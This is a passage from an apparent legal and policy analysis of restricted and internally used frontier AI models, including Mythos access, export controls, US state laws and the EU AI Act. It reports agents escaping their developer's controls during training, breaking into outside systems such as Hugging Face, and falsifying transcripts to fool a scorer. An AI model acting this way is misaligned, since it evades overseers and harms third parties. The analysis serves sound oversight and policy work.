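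Governments soon wanted a say in who could use the model. In late April, the White House opposed a plan to extend access to 120 companies, reportedly because of a shortage of computing power, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). By early June, after talks with the government, it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

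On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Mythos or Fable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later, the department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and it lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June.

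European bodies waited longer for access. In May, Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A European Commission spokesman said the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, also reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to its new model.

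Anthropic offered ENISA access around the end of May, but they then had to agree on terms. One issue was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. By September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5, but only for defensive use and without access to the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

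The delay may not have done much harm. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the Parliament that companies were already fixing their software with less sophisticated AI. Europeans also benefit when an American partner repairs a flaw in widely used software. But a restricted release lets the developer and its home government, neither of which is accountable to voters in other countries, decide whose systems get attention first.

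### OpenAI's wider door

OpenAI put fewer limits on who could apply. By April, it was extending its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, while roughly 50 organisations had Mythos Preview. TechInformed reports that OpenAI rejected both unrestricted release and access for only a few selected organisations, because attackers were already using AI.

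OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme adjusts a model's refusals to suit the user. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request for working code that exploits a published flaw. GPT-5.5 refuses this request by default but writes the code for a verified defender. Defenders who want help running the code against a live target need GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version with stronger identity checks. OpenAI did not intend that version to be much more capable, so the programme mostly restricted the use of abilities that the public model already had.

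The two companies' approaches have become more alike. Since October, individual researchers and bug hunters have been able to apply to Anthropic for Mythos models with some safeguards reduced. They need a paid plan and a government-issued photo ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* reserves the more permissive tiers for organisations.

At some point, a programme open to any qualified person starts to resemble a public release with an identity check. The sample clause proposed earlier allows at most 50 named customers. Mythos Preview's first group would roughly have fitted within that limit, but the expanded group of about 200 would not, and neither would OpenAI's thousands of participants. A numerical limit is crude, but without one, "selected customers" could describe almost any service that checks identities.

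### What a contract can do

Developers vet applicants to learn who holds an account. For the tier that allows simulated attacks, Anthropic asks testing firms for evidence such as a recognised accreditation, and it limits each organisation to 75 users. For the most permissive tier, it limits each organisation to 25 users and reviews applicants jointly with the American government. Applicants also attest that they have security controls, which is quick and easy, but a developer may discover a false attestation only after something has gone wrong.

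Logging helps a developer notice misuse and trace it to a customer. Mythos customers must normally let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, though some have exemptions. *Project Glasswing*, a separate summary of the system card, reports that automated classifiers monitored the first partners for misuse but did not block it. Not blocking makes sense for defenders whose legitimate work looks like hacking, but it could let a malicious insider get an answer before anyone reacted. Logs also create a risk, because a record of a security agency's sessions may list flaws the agency hasn't yet fixed.

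Contracts can also limit use. OpenAI bars customers of Daybreak, the current name for its cybersecurity programme, from reselling access or building it into products for others. Anthropic lets approved security firms serve clients if their staff review the results and the clients never prompt the model. It is not yet accepting applications for products that let clients do so. These rules closely resemble the sample clause's ban on onward supply, so such a ban is evidently workable. But they apply to a specialised service, and a company that licenses Model B for general business use probably wants to build products with it.

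An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. If a stranger sues one of Model B's customers, an indemnity could require the developer to pay. This may help the stranger collect, but the stranger must first win the case.

An audit clause that lets a developer inspect a customer's records could reveal that the customer has quietly opened the model to the public. But the developer doesn't have to use the clause, and it may not want to offend a large customer. Anthropic similarly reserves the right to withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. People outside a contract usually can't make a company use such a right. Regulators could require the developer to enforce these terms by making them conditions of an exemption.

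### A bank and a power company

Suppose two of Model B's forty customers are a bank that uses it to screen loan applicants and a power company that uses it to manage equipment. Neither lets the public use the model.

| What goes wrong | Who bears the loss | Whether they agreed to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The bank lends to people who can't repay | The bank | Yes, when it signed the licence |
| The bank refuses people who would have repaid | Mainly the applicants | No |
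| A thief takes applicants' details from the developer's logs | The applicants | No |
| The model's instructions damage a transformer | The power company | Yes, when it signed the licence |
| The damage causes a power cut | Households, shops and clinics | No |

The applicants had little choice about the model, although the bank might say they agreed to its use by ticking a box on a form that mentioned AI. They couldn't test the model or negotiate its terms, and their only alternative was to look for a loan elsewhere, perhaps from another bank that used the same model.

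Defenders of an exemption can point out that banks and power companies already have regulators. Those regulators may well be better than an AI office at judging a loan or a power cut. However, they see what the customer did with the model, not the developer's test results. If the same fault in a model affects customers in ten industries, each regulator may see only a few odd cases.

The contract also gives the two companies too little reason to prevent the power cut. Suppose it would cost the power company $20 million and everyone else $300 million, and a safeguard costing $1 million a year would reduce its yearly chance from 2% to 1%. The safeguard would save society an average of $3.2 million a year (1% of $320 million), but only $200,000 of that would go to the power company. Bargaining between the company and the developer can't solve this problem, because neither pays for the losses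 of households, shops and clinics.

Liability could change this. If the two companies expected to pay $80 million of the outside losses, the safeguard would save them $1 million a year (1% of $100 million), enough to cover its cost. The law would have to make them pay for a little over a quarter of the harm to others before they had a reason to act. The sample clause's condition on retained liability therefore matters more to outsiders than anything the companies are likely to write into the contract.

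### Millions of people without accounts

A model that its developer never offers to the public can still affect the public. If each of Model B's forty customers served a million different people, the model could affect 40 million people, none of whom had an account. American law once largely left energy trading between large companies to the companies themselves, under an exemption that critics called the Enron loophole.

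Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. The estimate is about attacks rather than mistakes by Mythos, but it shows how many people depend on the software that partners were using the model to examine. Many partners also use the model to write fixes, so some of its code probably ends up in products that the public uses every day.

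So far, the known effects on the public seem mostly good. Mozilla said it used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, which makes the browser safer for people who have never heard of the model. But a faulty fix would also reach those people through browser updates.

The sample clause handles this badly. It forbids customers to send the model input from the public, so the bank couldn't use it to read application forms. The power company could still use it, because only engineers and sensors send it input, although a failure there might hurt more people at once. The ban is a sensible protection against hidden instructions in a form or an email, but it isn't based on how many people the model's output affects. The clause should also require notice before a customer uses the model to run an essential service or to make important decisions about individuals.

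### Leaks, misuse and copying

Unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat guessed where the model was located. They used information that hackers had taken from another company and had help from a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. They were still using the model two weeks later, though reportedly not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a vendor's systems. If that is how they got in, stricter vetting of the Glasswing partners would not have stopped them.

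David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. The risk does rise with the number of people. If each of 5,000 people has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is about 39% (1 − 0.9999^5000). For a group of 75, it is under 1%. Small groups are much safer, but a programme's total risk rises as it adds more of them.

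Lindner also said that China must already have breached the model, but he offered no direct evidence. The chat group gained access to a model running on someone else's computers, and the operator can shut off that access. None of the reports describes anyone copying the weights, which would be far worse.

Outsiders can also gain a restricted model's abilities through a public version of the same model. The June export controls followed a warning that researchers had found a way around safety guardrails and could access unrestricted hacking abilities. Because Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, restricting Mythos to vetted users protects people only as long as Fable's safeguards hold.

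### Quicker withdrawal and a head start

Supporters of restricted access are right that misuse is easier to trace when a model has a small number of known users. Their claim that such a model can also be withdrawn more quickly is weaker, because a developer can shut off any model that it runs on its own or a cloud provider's computers, however many customers the model has. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled both the restricted and the public model on the same Friday.

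Restricted access may make a shutdown less disruptive, because the developer can warn each customer and arrange a substitute. There was little time for that in June, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries. If the power company had relied on Model B to run its equipment, a sudden withdrawal could itself have caused a power cut. Contracts for essential services should require a backup that works without the model.

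The best argument for restricted access is that it gives defenders time. In about eight weeks, the first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, or roughly 200 per partner. An immediate public release would have let attackers search for the same flaws at the same time. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the update. Anthropic says checking, disclosing and fixing flaws is now the bottleneck.

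The head start is also temporary. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. It also thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would eventually need advanced cyber tools, far more than any small programme can serve. The sample clause's six-month limit would suit this head start better than a permanent exemption.

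## How American frontier AI laws treat models that are not released

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, and none exempts a model because the public can't use it. New York and Illinois took their main definitions from California almost word for word. But all three treat released and unreleased models differently, because some duties begin when a developer supplies a model to someone else, while others begin when the developer trains or uses one.

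Only California's law, SB 53, was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although many of the Illinois law's duties start in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

### What counts as deployment

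Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer deploys a model when it lets a third party use, change or copy the model, or combine it with other programs. A single third party is enough, whether it is a member of the public or a bank. Model B's developer therefore deploys it when the first of the forty customers gets access. Anthropic's partners were also third parties, so the limited release of Mythos Preview was presumably a deployment in California.

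A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. A smaller developer's report could fit on one page, with contact details, the release date, the model's languages and output types, its intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment, so METR can test Model A without triggering a report. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version before final passage, adds "researching" to this exception. Under that version, a university team could study whether Model A deceives its users, and the model still wouldn't count as deployed. The exception covers only research on the model itself, so a team that used Model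 A to work on an open question in mathematics would fall outside it.

A developer might try to use the exception by calling its first forty customers testers. They would send feedback, but they would also do their ordinary work with the model and perhaps pay for it. The exception depends on the "primary purpose" of the access, so a court would probably not accept a year-long paid trial as testing. A free two-month trial would be harder to judge.

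New York's law has a separate exemption for certain research institutions. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models, along with Empire AI, a research computing consortium. No state exempts a company's own research, so calling Model A a research model would not exempt its developer.

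### Duties that apply without a release

A large developer must publish a safety framework and send the state confidential summaries of its assessments of internal use, whether or not it deploys anything. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including the risk from a model that no outsider has seen.

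The statute requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Carnegie Endowment (2025) reads this as a duty to explain, before extensive internal use, why the company thinks its safeguards are adequate. The actual requirement is a little weaker, since the company only has to describe how it approaches the review.

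Illinois's law does not define "extensively," and neither do California's or New York's. Only a few OpenAI staff used the company's research model, yet the company launched tens of thousands of agents in one set of experiments. That use is light if measured by people but very heavy if measured by agents. A developer can define the term in its own framework, which it must then follow. New York's regulator could also define it by rule, because the RAISE Act lets it write regulations to carry out the law. California's law gives its emergency office no such general power.

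The missing definition of "extensive" matters less than it might, because the word affects only the review before a decision. The parts of the framework on managing risks from internal use and on stopping a model from getting around oversight apply to any internal use, as do the confidential summaries. If Model A's developer insisted that its use was not extensive, it could skip the review but would still have to meet the other requirements.

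A less obvious gap concerns models in training. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. But the laws define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than that, and they require developers to report only incidents involving frontier models. On a literal reading, Model A would not become a frontier model until a third of the way through its run of 3×10^26 operations, and its developer would have no duty to report an earlier escape, however serious. A court might read the definition more broadly, but the gap could matter in practice because the agents that first tried to escape OpenAI's controls in May did so during training.

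The states also differ in ways that affect internal models:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who sets the schedule for confidential summaries, if not quarterly | The developer | The developer, with the regulator's agreement | The developer, with the regulator's agreement |
| Whether the law expressly lets officials pass those summaries to other agencies | No | Yes | No |
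| Registration of large developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit of large developers | No | No | From 2028 |

The row on sharing supports Arnold and Llerena's complaint about reports that stay inside one state agency. They expect these summaries to be among the most likely sources of information relevant to national security, which is mostly a federal responsibility.

The duty to register applies earliest, before a model is finished. In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The penalty is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees. New York's law also covers only models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. If Model A's developer trained it in Texas and only staff in California used it, New York's law would not cover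 it.

Illinois's audits should do more for internal models, because the auditor checks compliance with the whole framework, including the parts on internal use. But the drafters seem to have had released products in mind. A developer must keep the full audit report for as long as a model "is deployed plus 5 years", which sets no clear period for a model it never deploys.

### Revenue and Model C

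All three states call a frontier developer "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. California's threshold was $100 million until late in the bill's passage, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The change did not affect companies like Model C's developer, which has no revenue and so would fall below either threshold.

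Model C's developer doesn't have to adopt a framework, send summaries or register. It must still report critical safety incidents, but none of the three laws would fine it for failing to do so, because their penalty clauses name only large developers. California's whistleblower protections still apply, and they may be the most enforceable part of the law for Model C, since an employee who sues successfully over retaliation can recover legal fees.

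Counting the previous year's revenue also creates a delay. If the company released a product in February 2027 and earned $3 billion by December, it would not become a large developer until 1 January 2028. Counting affiliates' revenue works better, because it stops a rich company from avoiding large-developer status by moving Model A into a new subsidiary with no revenue. It doesn't help with Model C, because an investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the company. Nvidia's stake in Safe Superintelligence, the real company closest to the Model C case, would not make that company a large developer unless the stake gave Nvidia control.

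By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a large frontier developer so that it applies to "well-resourced" developers. A company that spends $2 billion a year clearly fits that description. But the department can only advise, because legislators removed an earlier provision that would have let the attorney general change the definition by regulation.

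### Two federal bills

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would bar developers that don't comply from deploying models outside their own custody. Selling access to Model B would therefore require compliance, while Models A and C would be subject only to requests for material.

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, goes much further. It uses California's definition of deployment but covers internal use in several other provisions. A large developer's framework would have to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally, even if that use is not extensive. The largest developers would also need a licensed outside organisation to assess their safeguards, including those for internal use, at least every six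 months.

The bill's emergency powers would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No state law in this section gives officials that power. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

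The bill also lets a developer delay the public report if it supplies a model under confidentiality obligations for reasons of security or national security. The developer can wait until it deploys the model without those obligations, but must give the report to the Commerce Department by the time the restricted deployment begins. A programme like the first release of Mythos Preview might qualify. Model B probably would not, because ordinary commercial secrecy is not one of the permitted reasons.

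Model C is again the difficult case. A developer is "large" under the bill only if it earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. Model C's developer spent $6 billion in that time but earned nothing, so it stays in the lowest tier. A rule based on spending alone, like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, would include it. Among real companies, Safe Superintelligence is the obvious concern.

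The bill treats the lowest tier more strictly than the states do. Model C's developer would be subject to the emergency powers and would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours or face fines of up to $1 million a day. But it would not have to register or report on its internal use, so the Secretary might not know enough about the company to use those powers. A single licence worth $51 million, less than 1% of what the company had spent, would move it into the large tier. The bill measures both figures every month, so the company would move up much sooner than under state law.

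The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in this field, a clause that Trahan's office says is aimed at SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. Federal coverage of unreleased models would mostly be broader than state coverage. The drawback would come later if the federal thresholds turned out to be wrong, because the Commerce Department could raise them but not lower them, and California could no longer act on its own to close the gap around Model C.

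Neither bill seems likely to pass soon. In September, Mission Local reported that the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI. Any bill Congress has not passed before its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The table shows the main duties for each invented model, assuming that the developers of Models A and B count as large under every law and that all three companies operate in the states concerned.

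| Law or bill | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework, confidential summaries and incident reports | The same, plus a public report | Incident reports, with no fine in the act for failing to make them |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California, plus registration | The same, plus a public report | As in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in New York, with the framework and yearly audits from 2028 | The same, plus a public report | As in California |
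| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Materials on request | Compliance with the federal programme before supply | Materials on request |
| FRONTIER Act | Framework, audit, registration, confidential summaries and incident reports, with possible emergency orders | The same, plus a public report | Incident reports backed by fines, with possible emergency orders |

### Whether OpenAI had to report the July break-in

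A duty to report incidents involving Model A is useful only if the law's definition of an incident covers what such models do. California, New York and Illinois recognise four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. Two of these require death or injury, resulting either from someone accessing, stealing or altering a model's weights or from loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena take to mean actual mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents in July, but nobody was hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

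The fourth kind of incident requires no harm. It occurs when a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena divide this definition into three elements and find each uncertain. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overlooks this kind of incident when it describes the duty as limited to incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm.

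They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, because the agents got around its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But they could also see the agents as using every available means to solve the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. Evidence since then makes deception more likely. Wijk and colleagues reported in August that agents had falsified some of their transcripts to fool the automated scorer. A lawyer could still argue that a scorer measures a model and is not one of the developer's "controls or monitoring".

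Readers also disagree about whether the law covers an incident that happened during an evaluation. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour in question, which is deceiving the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena therefore think the incident arguably falls outside the exclusion. KQED, however, reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running, and Mission Local likewise describes the duty as covering incidents outside an evaluation. Arnold and Llerena's reading seems better, because the broader exclusion would exempt almost anything a model did during a test, which is when several of the 2026 incidents happened.

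The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest element to show. Arnold and Llerena point out that nearly every improvement in AI could make a model's actions more serious, and that an incident with little financial loss and no injuries falls far short of mass harm. But California's definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision. Hundreds of agents joined a cyberattack that nobody had ordered, which is some evidence that a much worse attack has become more likely. It is unclear how much more likely such an attack must be for the increase to be "material."

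The definition applies only if every element is present, which makes it much narrower than it looks. Suppose a company's lawyer thinks there is an 80% chance that a court would find deception, an 80% chance that it would find the evaluation exclusion did not apply, and a 30% chance that it would find a material increase in risk. If these judgements are independent, the chance that the company has to report is only 19% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3). Arnold and Llerena object that officials often can't judge such questions without the information a report would give them.

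The state interpreted the law narrowly. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the governor's emergency office said that the incident "did not meet the threshold". He spoke before Wijk and colleagues published their evidence of falsified transcripts, so the office's answer might be different now. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That aim is reasonable because minor reports could overwhelm a small office, but the July incident was hardly minor.

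Legislators were less satisfied. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED in July that he still thought it was strong. By September, he had told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident.

New York nearly had a broader law in force at the time. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes the original RAISE Act's wider definition of an incident, which could include events before any harm occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, and it was due to take effect 90 days later. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, she signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that replaced the text with one modelled on California's and postponed the law until 2027. Without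 that amendment, OpenAI might have had to report the July incident to New York if it developed, deployed or operated the models there.

A report to California would have added little to what OpenAI soon published. The state's form covers the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Prompt reporting might matter more in other cases. After documenting the Medicare break-in, OpenAI took at least 29 days to email the Australian government, almost twice California's deadline and nearly ten times New York's, though neither law requires a developer to tell the victim.

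### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still being trained or evaluated. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted developers to monitor these models for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who has often criticised OpenAI, welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers.

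OpenAI's definition would be an improvement but would not cover every case from the summer. It fits the Hugging Face break-in and probably the Medicare one, where an agent read non-public statistics. It doesn't fit the German wiki case, because the agents filled the site with unwanted posts but took nothing confidential. It also doesn't fit the early escapes in May, when agents got past OpenAI's own controls but had not yet attacked anyone else. A good definition should include those escapes, because they were warnings that might have prevented the later break-in.

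Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, objected that the new duties could protect OpenAI from competition. He argued that staff, monitoring tools and review committees cost a start-up relatively more than they cost OpenAI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had told Governor Newsom a year earlier that early-stage teams often can't absorb such costs. The objection is much weaker for companies that train models above 10^26 operations, because they need a great deal of money before they can start. It would be strong if the duties applied to every AI company. Kimura also accepts that the protections may be necessary even if they help OpenAI.

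OpenAI made its request with only days left in California's legislative session, and no amendment appears to have followed. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still listed better reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to do. The state's yearly review may not help, because the Department of Technology is only required to consider which models and developers the law covers, not how it defines a critical safety incident. Legislators would have to take up that definition themselves.

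### The White House accord

The federal government has meanwhile relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies, which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

Safety teams and auditors can examine a whole company, so their work could include models that it uses only internally. It is less clear whether they must examine those models, and much may depend on the minimum standards for internal controls, due by 31 January 2027. If those standards cover only released products, an auditor could approve a company without examining its most capable model. Safe Superintelligence is not among the six companies, so even strict standards would not apply to it.

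## How European, Chinese and South Korean law draw the line

European law may cover a model that no outsider can use. South Korean law may cover it if its developer sells other AI, and China's main rules on generative AI don't cover it. The European Union's AI Act has the most complicated test. Lawyers are now arguing about that test because OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems shortly before the EU gained the power to fine the two companies.

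### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The Act treats AI models and AI systems separately. A model is the trained network, and a system is what people use, which combines a model with other parts such as an interface, software tools and access to files. ChatGPT is a system, and so is a coding agent that only a developer's own engineers can use.

Article 2(1)(a) of the EU AI Act applies to companies that place an AI system on the market or put one into service. For general-purpose AI models, it mentions only placing on the market. Placing on the market means making a system or model available in the Union for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Putting into service is broader because it includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives its Dublin staff an internal coding agent therefore seems to put a system into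 service, even though it doesn't sell the agent.

That alone brings few duties. The Act's main requirements for systems apply to high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, but not to writing code. Some of these requirements have not yet taken effect. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the date from which certain users of high-risk systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights.

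The duties that matter most for Model A are protecting it from theft, assessing severe risks and reporting serious incidents. The Act places these duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", so they apply only if the developer has placed the model itself on the market.

Model A is large enough for the Act to presume systemic risk. The presumption applies above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and each of the three invented models used 3×10^26. According to the European Commission, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it. A company planning a run of that size knows from the start that its model will reach the threshold. But the Act defines a model's provider as a company that places it on the market, so a developer that never intends to do so can argue that it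 doesn't have to notify the Commission.

### When internal use counts as placing on the market

Recital 97 partly closes this gap. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles, and courts use them to interpret the articles but not to override them. Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. But it exempts developers from the duties for models when they use their own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

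In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission turned these two limits into a test for coverage. A developer counts as placing a model on the market if it uses the model for internal processes that either are essential to a product or service for third parties or affect the rights of people in the Union.

Some cases are easy under this test. If Model A's developer uses it to screen job applicants in Paris, the screening affects the applicants' rights, so the duties apply. If Model A checks every request to the company's public chatbot for signs of misuse, it is probably essential to that product.

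It is harder to decide whether a model used for AI research is "essential". Suppose Model A writes 80% of the code for the chatbot, and engineers could take over the work within six months at twice the cost. The developer could say that the model is convenient but not essential, since people could do the job. A regulator could reply that the chatbot, as the company now builds and sells it, depends on the model. If Model A works only on a successor that isn't yet a product, the regulator's argument is even weaker. The Commission's published summary of the guidelines gives no measure of "essential", so the word may cause the same trouble as "extensively" in the American state laws.

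The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a developer that disagrees would have to be willing to defend its reading in court.

Model B is a simpler case because the Act covers it from the first European licence. Supplying a model through a programming interface, a cloud service or a download counts as placing it on the market, even if none of the customers are members of the public. Responsibility is also unlikely to pass to one of the forty customers. Under the guidelines, a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which for Model B means more than 10^26 operations.

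### The two research exemptions

Article 2(6) exempts a model or system that a developer has built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts the activity of researching, testing and developing a model before it goes on the market or into service.

In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) reads Article 2(6) narrowly. On this reading, the word "sole" excludes a model with any second purpose, so Model A would lose the exemption once staff used it to draft contracts or fix the company's website. The Act also contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, but defines neither.

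Pistillo fills the gap with a distinction from EU chemicals law. That law treats research as scientific if it is done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance per year, and treats work to scale up or improve a production process as product-oriented. By analogy, training a model to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour would be scientific, while finding a better way to train the company's next model would not.

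This gives sensible results, but he accepts that courts may not follow it. The Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale, and EU data protection law counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. A company's purpose can also be hard to determine, because it may use a discovery about how models work directly in its next model. If a court preferred the broader meaning from data protection law, a version of Model A that did only AI research might qualify for the exemption. The Act would then not cover the use that most worries supporters of wider coverage.

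The exemption in Article 2(8) ends when the developer puts the model into service, which on Pistillo's reading includes internal use. As with other triggers, it is hard to say when testing became use. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as a temporary trial that a developer runs outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data on how a system performs. If an agent escapes from a sealed test onto the internet, the test probably doesn't become such a trial, even though the agent's effects are real.

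### The case for covering Model A, and the case against

Pistillo argues that the Act covers most internal use of frontier models. The Act applies to an AI system that a developer puts into service for its own use. A frontier model is of little use to staff until the developer connects it to tools, files and computing power, which makes it part of a system. Under Recital 97, a model inside such a system counts as placed on the market, so the duties for models apply as well as those for systems. Only a model that nobody has built into a working system, or one that qualifies for a research exemption, would fall outside the Act.

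He also argues that if the Act covered internal systems but not internal general-purpose models, a company would have duties for a weak, specialised system but none for its most capable model. Legislators probably would not have wanted that, although he notes that some lawyers think the duties for general-purpose models are deliberately lighter.

Opponents of coverage can point out that Article 2(1)(a) includes "putting into service" for systems but omits it for models in the same sentence, which looks deliberate. Article 3(63) also excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model any model used for research, development or prototyping before it goes on the market. If Model A only does research and never goes on the market, it may not be a general-purpose model under the Act, however capable it is.

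Recital 97 also supports opponents more than Pistillo allows. The sentence exempting purely internal processes uses the phrase "in any case", which suggests that it limits the sentence about building a model into a system. Pistillo quotes the exemption only in a footnote, and his main argument doesn't answer it. He cites the Commission's guidelines as listing use for "internal processes" among the examples of placing on the market, but the Commission's summary attaches the two conditions about products and rights. He also rejects a broad reading of another recital because a recital can't depart from the articles. Opponents can make the same objection to using Recital 97 to extend "placing on the market" to a model that never leaves the company.

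The contrary reading seems stronger for a model that only does research, and the Commission's middle position seems best for one that supports products on sale. The Act's duties for models would then apply to Model A at some times and not others as its work changed, even if its abilities and who could use it stayed the same. Even Apollo Research's summary of the memorandum, *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), describes internal models as "not obviously within the scope" of the Act.

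### What the Code of Practice asks before release

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to continue developing or using the model only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must consider whether a model can automate AI research. They also set points during development for lighter evaluations, based for example on training compute or the number of people with access.

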